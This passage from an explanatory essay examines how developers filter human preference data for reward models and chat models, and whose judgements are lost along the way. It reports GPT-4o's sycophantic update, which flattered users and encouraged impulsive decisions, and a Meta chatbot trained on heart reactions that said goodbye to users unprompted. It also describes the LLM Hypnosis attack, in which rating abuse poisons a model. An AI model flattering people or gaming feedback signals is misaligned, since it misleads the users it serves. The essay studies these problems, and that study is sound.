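Yeh and Li trained eight reward models on the dataset they wanted to clean. For each pair of answers, they subtracted each model's score for the answer the person rejected from its score for the one the person chose, then averaged these gaps across the models. A negative gap means that the reward model favours the rejected answer. They flagged a fixed percentage of pairs, those with the lowest average gaps. If people made mistakes on only 5% of the pairs, a 20% cut-off would flag at least three sound judgements for every mistake.

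The committee consists of reward models that other teams had already trained and published. A model counts as voting against Ruth if it scores the answer she rejected higher than the one she chose. Under the majority rule, four votes against her out of six are enough to discard her judgement, and a three–three tie leaves it in place.

The heuristic filters mostly ignore what the person chose. One keeps only the 6,000 prompts that a tagging model gives the most topic labels, which discards the great majority of judgements in Anthropic-HH. Another measures how much the prompt helps a model predict an answer. One version of this filter reverses a person's choice based on the difference in this score between the two answers, which is weak evidence of which answer the person preferred.

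### Seventy against thirty

Suppose 100 people each see a slightly different invitation and choose between a short refusal and an apologetic one. Seventy choose the short refusal and 30 the apologetic one. If the reward model treats these pairs alike, the best-fitting gap between the two refusals' reward scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A filter that favours short refusals then flags 20 of the 30 choices of the apologetic one.

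| What the developer does with the 20 | Short refusal and apology | Best-fitting gap | Predicted share preferring the short refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 70 and 30 | ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 | 70% |
| Deletes them | 70 and 10 | ln 7 ≈ 1.95 | 87.5% |
| Reverses them | 90 and 10 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | 90% |

A contested preference now looks settled. It would look even more settled if all 100 people had judged exactly the same pair. The committee scores the answers without information about the people, so it would have flagged all 30 votes for the apology.

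The developer might reply that the 20 were careless. If so, about 20 more careless people probably chose the short refusal over the apology, since random clicks fall on both sides. This kind of filter can't catch the second group because their votes agree with the model. Without either group, the split would be 50 to 10, with a gap of ln 5, or 1.61. Deleting only the first group makes the gap too large, and reversing their votes makes it larger still.

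### Majority voting

Storing only the majority's choice on each pair can also discard individual judgements, even without a filter. Developers usually ask several people because one person's answer is unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in only 68% of 75 cases. The researchers responded by testing their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better", which excluded every mild preference from the test.

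Asking more people per pair makes a minority harder to see in the majority labels. Suppose 70% of the annotator pool prefers short refusals, and the developer draws annotators at random for each of many similar pairs. The short refusal wins 78% of the majority labels with three annotators per pair, 84% with five and 90% with nine. The best-fitting gap rises from 0.85 with one annotator to 1.29, 1.64 and 2.21. Nine annotators per pair therefore distort this preference about as much as reversing 20 of the 30 dissenters, even though every vote was counted.

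*Diverging Preferences* compared reward models trained on majority labels with reward models trained on every annotator's label. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the majority-label model gave its favoured answer a 66% chance of being preferred, compared with 58% for the model trained on all the labels. Keeping all the labels helped there, but on pairs that divided the annotators, both kinds of model still scored the two answers about as far apart as on pairs where people agreed. The researchers got better results by training a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one.

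### Training that assumes people are wrong

A developer can also leave every judgement in the dataset and change the training formula so that some of them count for less. Many developers now train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and applies a similar logistic penalty to the language model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version called robust DPO, which assumes that people mistakenly swap the two answers at a known rate, ε:

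L_robust = [(1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary penalty, and L(rejected, chosen) is the penalty if the label were reversed. The subtraction cancels the expected effect of labelling mistakes. If a share p of people chose answer A, training with this formula has the same best fit as ordinary training would have if the share were (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

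For the 70–30 split, an assumed error rate of 10% turns 70% into 75%, and a rate of 20% turns it into 83%. At 30%, the formula attributes the whole minority to error and the gap grows without limit. According to the guide, rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation. If 20% of labels really are accidental swaps, 83% is the right answer, but the developer can't tell from the votes alone whether that many are.

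Other methods estimate the error for each pair separately. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method called SelectiveRM. It matches people's ratings to the reward model's predictions and gives each match a penalty, which rises with the difference in meaning between the two texts and the gap between the rating and the prediction. The developer sets a quota, κ, for how much of the data the software must match. At κ = 0.6, it leaves out the 40% with the highest penalties. An unusual rating of an ordinary answer gets a high penalty, whether the person was careless or had unusual taste.

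Pan and colleagues list "subjective bias" among the causes of noise, alongside fatigue and inattention. *CleanRM* (2026), which uses a small set of trusted judgements to help train a reward model, likewise treats subjective and mistaken judgements as the same problem, and assumes a "true preference" behind each one. That assumption suits questions about dates or arithmetic, but on the family invitation it defines Ruth as wrong before training begins.

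Estimates of the amount of noise also vary widely. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for probable labelling errors, on several public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labelled by people and AI together, 39% of Anthropic-HH, and 48% of a dataset of preferences from online forums. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) takes the gentler approach of weighting the training data. Weights and altered formulas both leave the data files unchanged, so an outsider who inspected the dataset would still find Ruth's vote and might reasonably conclude that it had counted in full.

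### Why people and reward models disagree

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, which predates PrefCleanBench, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the human choices in Anthropic-HH with the scores of eight reward models. None of the models agreed with the person on 7% of the pairs, and only one to three did on another 19%. Together, these pairs made up over 25% of the dataset. Their share was 39% in the part where crowdworkers had chosen the less harmful answer, and 21% in the part about helpfulness.

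To find out why, the researchers sampled 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement, and had three new annotators judge each pair. Unlike the original crowdworkers, these annotators could say that both answers were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices.

Some of the original labels were plainly mistakes. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the crowdworker rejected an answer that recommended a bed and toys and chose one that suggested asking the dog. Among pairs where all eight reward models and most of the new annotators contradicted the original label, the researchers attributed 64% to mislabelling.

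By contrast, mislabelling accounted for only 2% of the cases where the new annotators disagreed among themselves. The researchers traced 94% to subjective questions, different ideas of what makes an answer good, or different thresholds for the same fault. For example, one annotator might prefer travel tips that suggest a zoo and another might prefer tips that suggest a shopping street, and neither has made an error.

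Yeh, Tao and colleagues therefore proposed a method that treats the groups differently. It reverses a label when all eight models contradict it, and keeps most of the pairs on which the models are split. It deletes the 31% of harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agree with the person, because both answers in those pairs were often bad. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o rated answers from a model trained on the revised data at least as good as those from a model trained on the original data.

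The method is more careful than applying one rule to every case, but it still sorts cases by group rather than by cause. The researchers themselves coded 18% of the cases it would reverse as coming from subjective questions or differing standards. They also report that accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on its own version of the test data. Removing difficult pairs and reversing contradicted labels makes a test easier, so some of the gain may come from the changes to the test data.

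### Deleting against reversing

PrefCleanBench covers Anthropic-HH, PKU-SafeRLHF, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback. For the main experiment, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset. A reward model that was not used in the cleaning then scored the trained models' answers.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
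|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Model judge, delete | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| Model judge, reverse | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, delete | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, reverse | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Committee majority, delete | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Committee majority, reverse | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
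| Whole committee, delete | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Whole committee, reverse | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |

Deleting the judgements that most of the committee contradicted gave the best average reward on all four datasets, and was the only one of the 13 methods that did better than no cleaning on every dataset. Across all methods and datasets, cleaning lowered the average reward in 30 of 52 cases. A developer who picks a filter because cleaning sounds prudent could easily end up with a worse model, even by the benchmark's own measure.

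Deletion beat reversal in 16 of 20 comparisons. To see why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Swapping the labels can't fix a poor prompt, and some of the flagged labels were correct, so reversal made them wrong while deletion only removed them.

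The exceptions are fairly consistent with the earlier study. Many of the labels in Anthropic-HH that every model contradicts are plain mistakes, and reversing the labels that all six models rejected worked better there than deleting them (6.842 against 6.278).

On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the pairs that all six models rejected lowered the average reward from 6.318 to 3.273. The majority rule deletes all of those pairs and more, yet it raised the reward to 8.478. This is hard to explain if the filter is simply removing errors, because deleting the clearest errors shouldn't lower the reward so much.

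Yeh and Li also tried the majority rule with four other base models. Across these and Llama3-8B, the rule raised the average reward in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, including every one that used Anthropic-HH or PKU-SafeRLHF. Four of the five failures were small, and none was larger than about 0.3 points. But with a different training algorithm, the rule cut the reward on HelpSteer2 from 6.920 to 4.305.

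All of these scores come from a reward model. GPT-4o also compared 200 answers from each cleaned model with the uncleaned model's answers, and the two measures don't always agree. Reversing judgements on PKU-SafeRLHF scored very badly with the reward model, but GPT-4o still rated 55% of the answers at least as good as the uncleaned model's. People evaluated answers to only 50 prompts, all from Anthropic-HH, and their verdicts largely matched GPT-4o's.

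The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether the people whose judgements were deleted would like the resulting model more or less. It also can't show how many of those judgements were right, because nobody has a verified answer for each pair. Yeh and Li acknowledge this second limitation and warn that automatic cleaning may "remove minority viewpoints".

Four of the five numbers a developer would want are missing for the same reason.

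Assessing a filter would require knowing how many mistakes it caught and missed, and how many sound judgements it deleted and kept. PrefCleanBench can supply none of these counts, only the trained model's score after filtering.

### What developers have published

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI company Skywork, gives one of the fullest accounts of cleaning at scale. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples. In the second stage, software kept a pair if its label matched the scores of a reward model trained only on the human-checked data, and also matched either a second reward model or the language models.

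That left 14 million discarded pairs, which the team tried reversing and putting back. The average score of its best reward model on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Most of the discarded labels were probably not human judgements, because the team sent all the originally human-labelled pairs to the much smaller first stage. Even in that stage, a language model could replace a person's original label.

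Unlike PrefCleanBench, Liu and colleagues asked people to check samples of the filter's decisions. The people agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of its reversals, compared with 71% and 60% when the team used two of its older reward models as the filter. Even with the new filter, an 8% error rate across 14 million reversals would mean more than a million labels reversed wrongly.

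NVIDIA has published rules for discarding people's judgements. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor and NVIDIA's researchers excluded about half of the annotations collected. The team set its limit on disagreement to balance keeping data against reducing noise, and acknowledged that people may differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences". For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues say they dropped items with large disagreements because the task might be "overly subjective" or the annotators might have missed something.

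Keeping only the three closest scores can turn a tie into a clear preference. Suppose five people score a pair of answers 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second answer. All five scores average 0, which is a tie, and NVIDIA doesn't train reward models on ties. The three closest scores are 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The dataset then records the second answer as better, and the label doesn't reflect the two people who disagreed. NVIDIA reports very high agreement for the finished dataset, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but it measured this after removing the outlying scores, and it says the removal is one reason for the high agreement.

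These decisions carry over into later models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a reward model on HelpSteer3, together with votes from a public chatbot-comparison site and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same mixture. A team that downloads the finished labels inherits the exclusions without deciding on any of them, so a description of only its own data cleaning would leave them out.

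### Old preferences judging new ones

A reward model learns from past human choices. When a developer uses it as a filter, those past choices determine which new ones are kept, and the kept choices can then train the next filter. PrefCleanBench contains a small example. Yeh and Li used its committee to decide which judgements were unreliable in HelpSteer2, the dataset from which NVIDIA had excluded half the annotations. One committee member, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had been trained partly on HelpSteer2.

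A committee is supposed to guard against one model's peculiar tastes, but this works only if its members err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine language models from seven families fall short of that, using a standard formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18 effective votes, so the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but a test on preference pairs gave a similar 2.0 effective votes.

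Reward models can make the same errors because many have a common origin. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 on a leading benchmark shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. Three of the six reward models in PrefCleanBench's committee are versions of Google's Gemma-2-27B. The base model affects which answers a reward model prefers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured different values even after training on the same human choices, and that more preference data narrowed the difference but did not always remove it.

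Training can also exaggerate people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models trained on the same Skywork data often relied on superficial features more than human preferences justified. If such a model is used to filter feedback, it will tend to flag the people who resisted those features. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds that reward models may favour the writing style of language models they encountered in training.

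Unusual but valid judgements seem especially likely to be discarded. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tests models on riddles from many cultures, individual model judges rejected 25–29% of the answers that people had marked as different but valid, but only about 5% of those that people had simply marked correct. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a second judge would often have repeated the first one's mistake. Judging riddle answers differs from judging preferences, but a feedback filter with the same weakness would discard the kind of judgement that is hardest for a developer to replace.

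The defence of filtering is that cleaned data gives better models, and there is good evidence for this. Skywork's best reward model agreed with people on 81% of an internal test set, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Filtering can also remove less reliable labels. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, three language models labelled each pair, and the researchers discarded pairs without a unanimous verdict. Where human checkers reached a consensus, it matched 77% of the retained labels and 58% of the discarded ones.

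Skywork's experiments also suggest that this circularity can be broken. Eight rounds of cleaning guided by human-checked examples, with discarded pairs reversed and put back, raised the reward model's average score from 72.2 with the uncleaned data to 83.0. A comparable process that relied on models alone reached 74.5, so most of the gain depended on new human judgement. In one test, annotators with guidelines and research tools added 3.2 points, while those who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4.

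Accuracy, the usual measure of a better reward model, can't detect the loss in the 70–30 example because it depends only on which answer scores higher. A reward model with a gap of 0.85 and one with a gap of 2.20 both score the short refusal higher, so both match the judgements of 70% of people. A developer could therefore erase most of the dissent and see no change in the benchmark. To notice the loss, the developer would have to compare the predicted shares with the real ones, using unfiltered judgements.

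A developer can also use the same software without overruling anyone. Yeh, Tao and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck a label when every reward model contradicts it, and assigning extra annotators to pairs on which the models are split. The crowdworker who recommended consulting the dog would probably correct the mistake. Ruth would probably choose the apology again, which would give the developer a better reason to keep her vote.

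## How feedback from ordinary users is filtered

Unlike annotators, who answer questions the developer has chosen, users give feedback when they feel like it, often about an answer nobody else has seen. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot how to turn down an invitation, and it suggests a curt refusal. She clicks thumbs-down, comments "too blunt", and then types a kinder version into the chat. The developer now has a rating, a comment and a correction, and can use or ignore each one separately.

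### What a click sends to the developer

Ruth's click sends her conversation along with her opinion. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the whole conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Google also collects other recent chats. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, sending feedback gives the company the last 24 hours of a user's chats, even if she has turned off the setting that lets it use them to improve its AI. Trained reviewers read the feedback, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years.

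To object to one answer, a user has to share the whole conversation with the developer. Someone who has been discussing a divorce or an illness may well decide not to submit feedback, so the developer never learns of the objection.

The companies also exclude some users by account type. OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' data unless they opt in. Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, which covers Gemini Notebook, rules out training on the content of work and school accounts even when the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Employers and schools have good reasons to want this, but it skews the feedback towards people using personal accounts.

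None of the three companies discloses in these policies what share of ratings reaches training, how much weight a rating carries, or which ratings its software drops. OpenAI describes only one processing step, which is reducing the amount of personal information in its training data.

### How Meta has used clicks

Meta's researchers have published more. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji, or "love reaction". *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried five user signals and kept two.

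| What the user does | Han and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a heart | Counts as 1 | Tried, not kept |
| Clicks thumbs-up | Counts as 0 without a heart | Helps to choose training answers |
| Clicks thumbs-down | Counts as 0 | Tried, not kept |
| Writes a comment | Counts as 0 without a heart | Tried, not kept |
| Sends another message within ten minutes | Counts as 0 without a heart | Helps to choose training answers |

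Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues raised that share to 10% in the training examples, so each heart counts about 111 times as much, relative to a message without one, as it did in the raw traffic. They gave messages with a thumbs-down the same label as messages with no reaction.

The user's thumbs-down and comment would play no part in choosing training answers for the characters, and her correction could count in favour of the curt refusal. The software treats any further message within ten minutes as a sign that the user found the answer engaging, so typing a kinder version would register as approval.

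Meta has reasons to distrust clicks. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them a good night. A model that learned from these clicks would ask fewer questions and flatter people more. Han and colleagues saw a similar problem in a live test, where the version they trained hardest on heart reactions received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye when the user didn't want to leave.

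For the characters, Meta therefore relies mainly on paid annotators' preferences and uses user signals as a supplement. The annotators work on a sample of real conversations. Software first screens the conversations for privacy and safety, then removes prompts that closely resemble each other, keeping a proportion that Meta doesn't disclose. It also limits any one character to 3% of the sample. These steps keep popular characters from dominating the sample, but they also hide how common a complaint is. If a thousand people have nearly the same conversation and make the same complaint, the annotators may see only a few of those conversations. An annotator who finds a poor answer may rewrite it according to Meta's guidelines, so Ruth's conversation could improve the model through somebody else's correction.

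Noise alone is a weak reason to prefer cleaner feedback. In a side experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers. A reward model trained only on unanimous pairs agreed with unanimous verdicts 70.9% of the time, and one trained on a single randomly chosen label per pair did so 71.0% of the time. Habits that most users share, such as clicking on farewells, don't average out the way random disagreement largely does.

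### Helpers and trolls

Some users give false feedback on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of telling these "trolls" from helpful users. Its main question is whether to score single messages or whole users.

They built a test called SafetyMix out of messages that crowdworkers had already labelled safe or unsafe. They assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and, except in a comparison without trolls, made half of the users trolls of a single type. The standard type gave the wrong label 80% of the time, while other types labelled carelessly or called everything safe. To find suspicious labels, the software trained a classifier on part of the data and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the rest, rotating until it had checked everything. It could then delete each label that contradicted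 the classifier, delete everything from users who contradicted it too often, or do both. A softer method gave each judgement a score:

score = α · f(this judgement) + (1 − α) · (average f of the user's other judgements)

Here f is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose, and α sets how much weight that label gets relative to the user's other labels. Suppose α is 0.5 and the software deletes any label that scores below 0.5. If Ruth chooses a label that the classifier rates 30% likely, but her other labels average 90%, her label scores 0.6 and the software keeps it. The same label from someone whose other labels average 20% scores 0.25 and is deleted. Users who consistently disagree with the classifier therefore lose labels that would be kept if they disagreed only occasionally.

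The table shows how often the final model misjudged new messages.

| Method | No trolls | Trolls who swap labels | Careless users | Trolls who call subtle abuse safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Delete single labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Delete whole users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Delete both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Softer score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

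Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best against trolls who swapped labels. Deleting all of a user's feedback removed too much, because even trolls gave some correct labels. When there were no trolls, most filters made the model slightly worse by discarding good feedback. When trolls submitted only subtly abusive messages and labeled them all safe, every filter in the table did worse than no filter.

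The most successful filter reduced the model's error rate from 31% to 12% against the label-swapping trolls, even though only 54% of the labels it deleted were false. A developer who looked only at the finished model would conclude that the filter worked and would not notice that nearly half of the labels it discarded were correct.

Ju and colleagues then studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Once again, considering a user's other messages helped to identify the bad ones. But this test was about rude messages, so it can't show how well the method would recognise dishonest ratings.

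These experiments used a small classifier and about 200 training messages at a time, and Meta's later work took a different approach. Han and colleagues tried to filter out feedback that penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. This barely helped, so they kept nearly all the feedback, including adversarial examples, and used a separate safety reward to counter its harmful effects. In the characters project, Meta limits the influence of every user's clicks, so it doesn't need to identify trolls, but helpers lose influence too.

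Other researchers now use language models to interpret what users write. The system in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict, and only then scores it from 0 to 100. It treats sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort as unclear. This caution is sensible, but the system will probably discard more feedback from people who complain politely than from people who complain bluntly. Letting a model decide which complaints are right is also risky. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice things that models miss. If so, a filter that keeps only the complaints a model can confirm will discard some of the most useful ones.

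### Users who corrupt a model

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that developers can't safely assume honest ratings will outweigh malicious ones. An attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers, like any ordinary user, could make a model favour false claims or insecure code for other users. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, a model chose a false financial headline in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% before the attack.

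The attack was much weaker when the model had to write about invented facts in its own words, though insecure code still appeared in 60% of answers to open-ended programming tasks. The researchers used small open models, and commercial developers may have defences they couldn't test. But general benchmark scores barely changed, so a developer that checked only those could miss the damage.

This is the best reason for filtering users' feedback, and it supports looking for many similar ratings from one source. But sincere users can produce the same pattern. If speakers of a small language keep correcting the same mistranslated word, their ratings will also be few, persistent and nearly identical. A developer would need to read the corrections before treating them as an attack.

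### When OpenAI trusted clicks too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had enough evidence of the problem to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

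OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, was more specific. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

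Suppose, for example, that the primary reward favours a frank answer by 1 point and the click reward favours a flattering one by 2. If the click reward has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer wins by 0.4, but at a weight of 0.6 the flattering answer wins by 0.2. The judgements behind the primary reward then no longer decide the outcome, even though nobody has deleted them. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its actual weights, and it described its diagnosis as an early assessment.

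Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, although they didn't specifically flag sycophancy. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

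Managers, not an algorithm, discarded the testers' judgement. They had seen it but did not let it affect the launch. Their choice was not absurd, since the testers were a few insiders with only a vague unease, and overruling users on that basis would also have discarded human feedback. But users who had tried the model only briefly were poorly placed to notice a fault that felt pleasant at first.

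OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches, even when those concerns rest on testers' impressions and the metrics look good. It also planned sycophancy tests, an early trial that users could opt into, and fuller notes on each update. In its earlier post, OpenAI had said that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the explanation but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, according to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. Dropping the data entirely would prevent this particular failure, but it would also mean ignoring the many users who give a thumbs-down, which OpenAI observed usually means that something went wrong.

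These posts give an unusually candid account, but OpenAI chose what to disclose, and no outside body (what Bovens calls a forum) could question it.

### Why users have less recourse than annotators

An annotator works with a vendor and can often tell that something has happened because her pay or her tasks stop. An ordinary user has no contract to supply feedback and no pay to lose. The companies' policies allow them to use her feedback but do not commit them to doing so. If software classified her as a troll, her thumbs-down button could keep working as before. Social media platforms also ignore some people who repeatedly file baseless complaints, but those people can at least see whether the post they reported is still up.

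Privacy measures protect users, but they make it even harder for a company to tell a user later what it did with her correction. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it and doesn't combine it with her other conversations. Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the user's account. These practices may also limit the filters. Unless a company scores users before it separates their feedback from their identities, it can't compare a suspicious rating with the rest of that user's record, which was the most helpful evidence in Ju and colleagues' experiments.

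European users can ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers, but that right covers facts about a person, not a user's opinion of a refusal. If the chatbot suggests something kinder next month, Ruth won't know whether her feedback contributed to the change.

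## Whose judgements are lost

A filter that takes no account of religion, language or politics can still discard one group's judgements more often than another's. Checking for this disparate effect requires the discarded judgements and some information about the people who gave them. No commercial developer or labelling vendor appears to have published figures comparing how often its filters discard different groups' judgements. Academic datasets, survey research and tests of individual tools show that several common filters can have disparate effects, but not how large those effects are in the training of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

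### Majority voting

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz showed that majority labels can represent some annotators, and some social groups, less well than others. They asked dataset makers to release annotator-level labels, because nobody can check for this loss when a dataset includes only the combined labels.

Majority voting discards judgements even when the annotators are careful. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34.1%. In each disagreement, one of the three annotators is outvoted, so storing only the majority's choice would discard about 11% of individual judgements.

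These annotators clearly took the task seriously. They got between 95% and 100% of the gold questions right, and when they saw a comment again, they repeated their earlier label 93% of the time on average. Yet the share of comments they called sexist ranged from 32% to 55%, and the Moroccan annotators alone spanned nearly all of that range. The gold questions were clear cases, so they couldn't measure what each annotator counted as sexist in harder ones.

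The study can't show which communities' judgements are lost, because only two men and one woman labelled each dialect. A difference between the Moroccan and Egyptian labels may only reflect differences between six people. After a pilot in which some participants' labels diverged markedly from the rest, the researchers accepted only people who were natives, citizens and residents of the target country. The rule makes sense because they wanted each community's own judgement, but it also excluded some disagreement from a dataset designed to preserve it.

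Larger studies do find differences between groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered answers, so they are probably differences in odds rather than in points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed considerably about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

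These differences carried over into the models. Those trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, when OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. A filter that changes the mix of annotators could therefore change how the model behaves.

The researchers also found that keeping all the toxicity ratings reduced the toxicity of the models' answers by about 53% more than combining the ratings by majority vote. Each answer had about three ratings, so majority voting may also have left fewer training examples, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that a developer doesn't have to suppress disagreement to make a model safe.

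### Attention checks

Survey researchers have long worried about whom attention checks exclude. In *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014), Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found that the checks identified inattentive people and reduced noise. But the people who passed differed from those who failed in politically relevant ways, so dropping everyone who failed changed the population the survey represented.

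Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* (2019). Young and less educated people failed attention checks more often. Those who failed also answered faster and less consistently, so the checks were detecting real inattention. An accurate filter can therefore still have a disparate effect, because inattention may be more common in one group than another.

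Some failures may have other causes. A check with a long or tricky instruction also tests how well someone reads the language, and an upper time limit could exclude people who use a screen reader. Failure rates from surveys may not carry over to annotation, because annotators who see hundreds of checks learn what they look like and depend on passing them for their income.

Berinsky and his co-authors recommended using several checks and reporting results at different levels of attention, rather than excluding everyone who fails a single question. A developer could similarly train a small reward model with and without the low scorers' work and compare the two. If the models differ mainly on questions of taste, the filter is probably removing opinions as well as careless answers.

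### Detectors of AI-written text

The best-known evidence of bias in these detectors is *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, while they classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly.

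Many detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, and treat predictable text as a sign of AI. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their prose more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the share falsely flagged fell to about 12%, so an honest annotator could have avoided suspicion by having AI revise their writing.

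Newer detectors can do much better. For *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (2024), Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The bias is therefore not inevitable, but these detectors were tested on the same kind of essay they were trained on. Annotators' comments are much shorter and often concern technical details of two answers, so a good result on exam essays may not apply to them. A vendor would have to test the detector on comments that its own annotators had certainly written themselves.

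### Filters that compare people with a model

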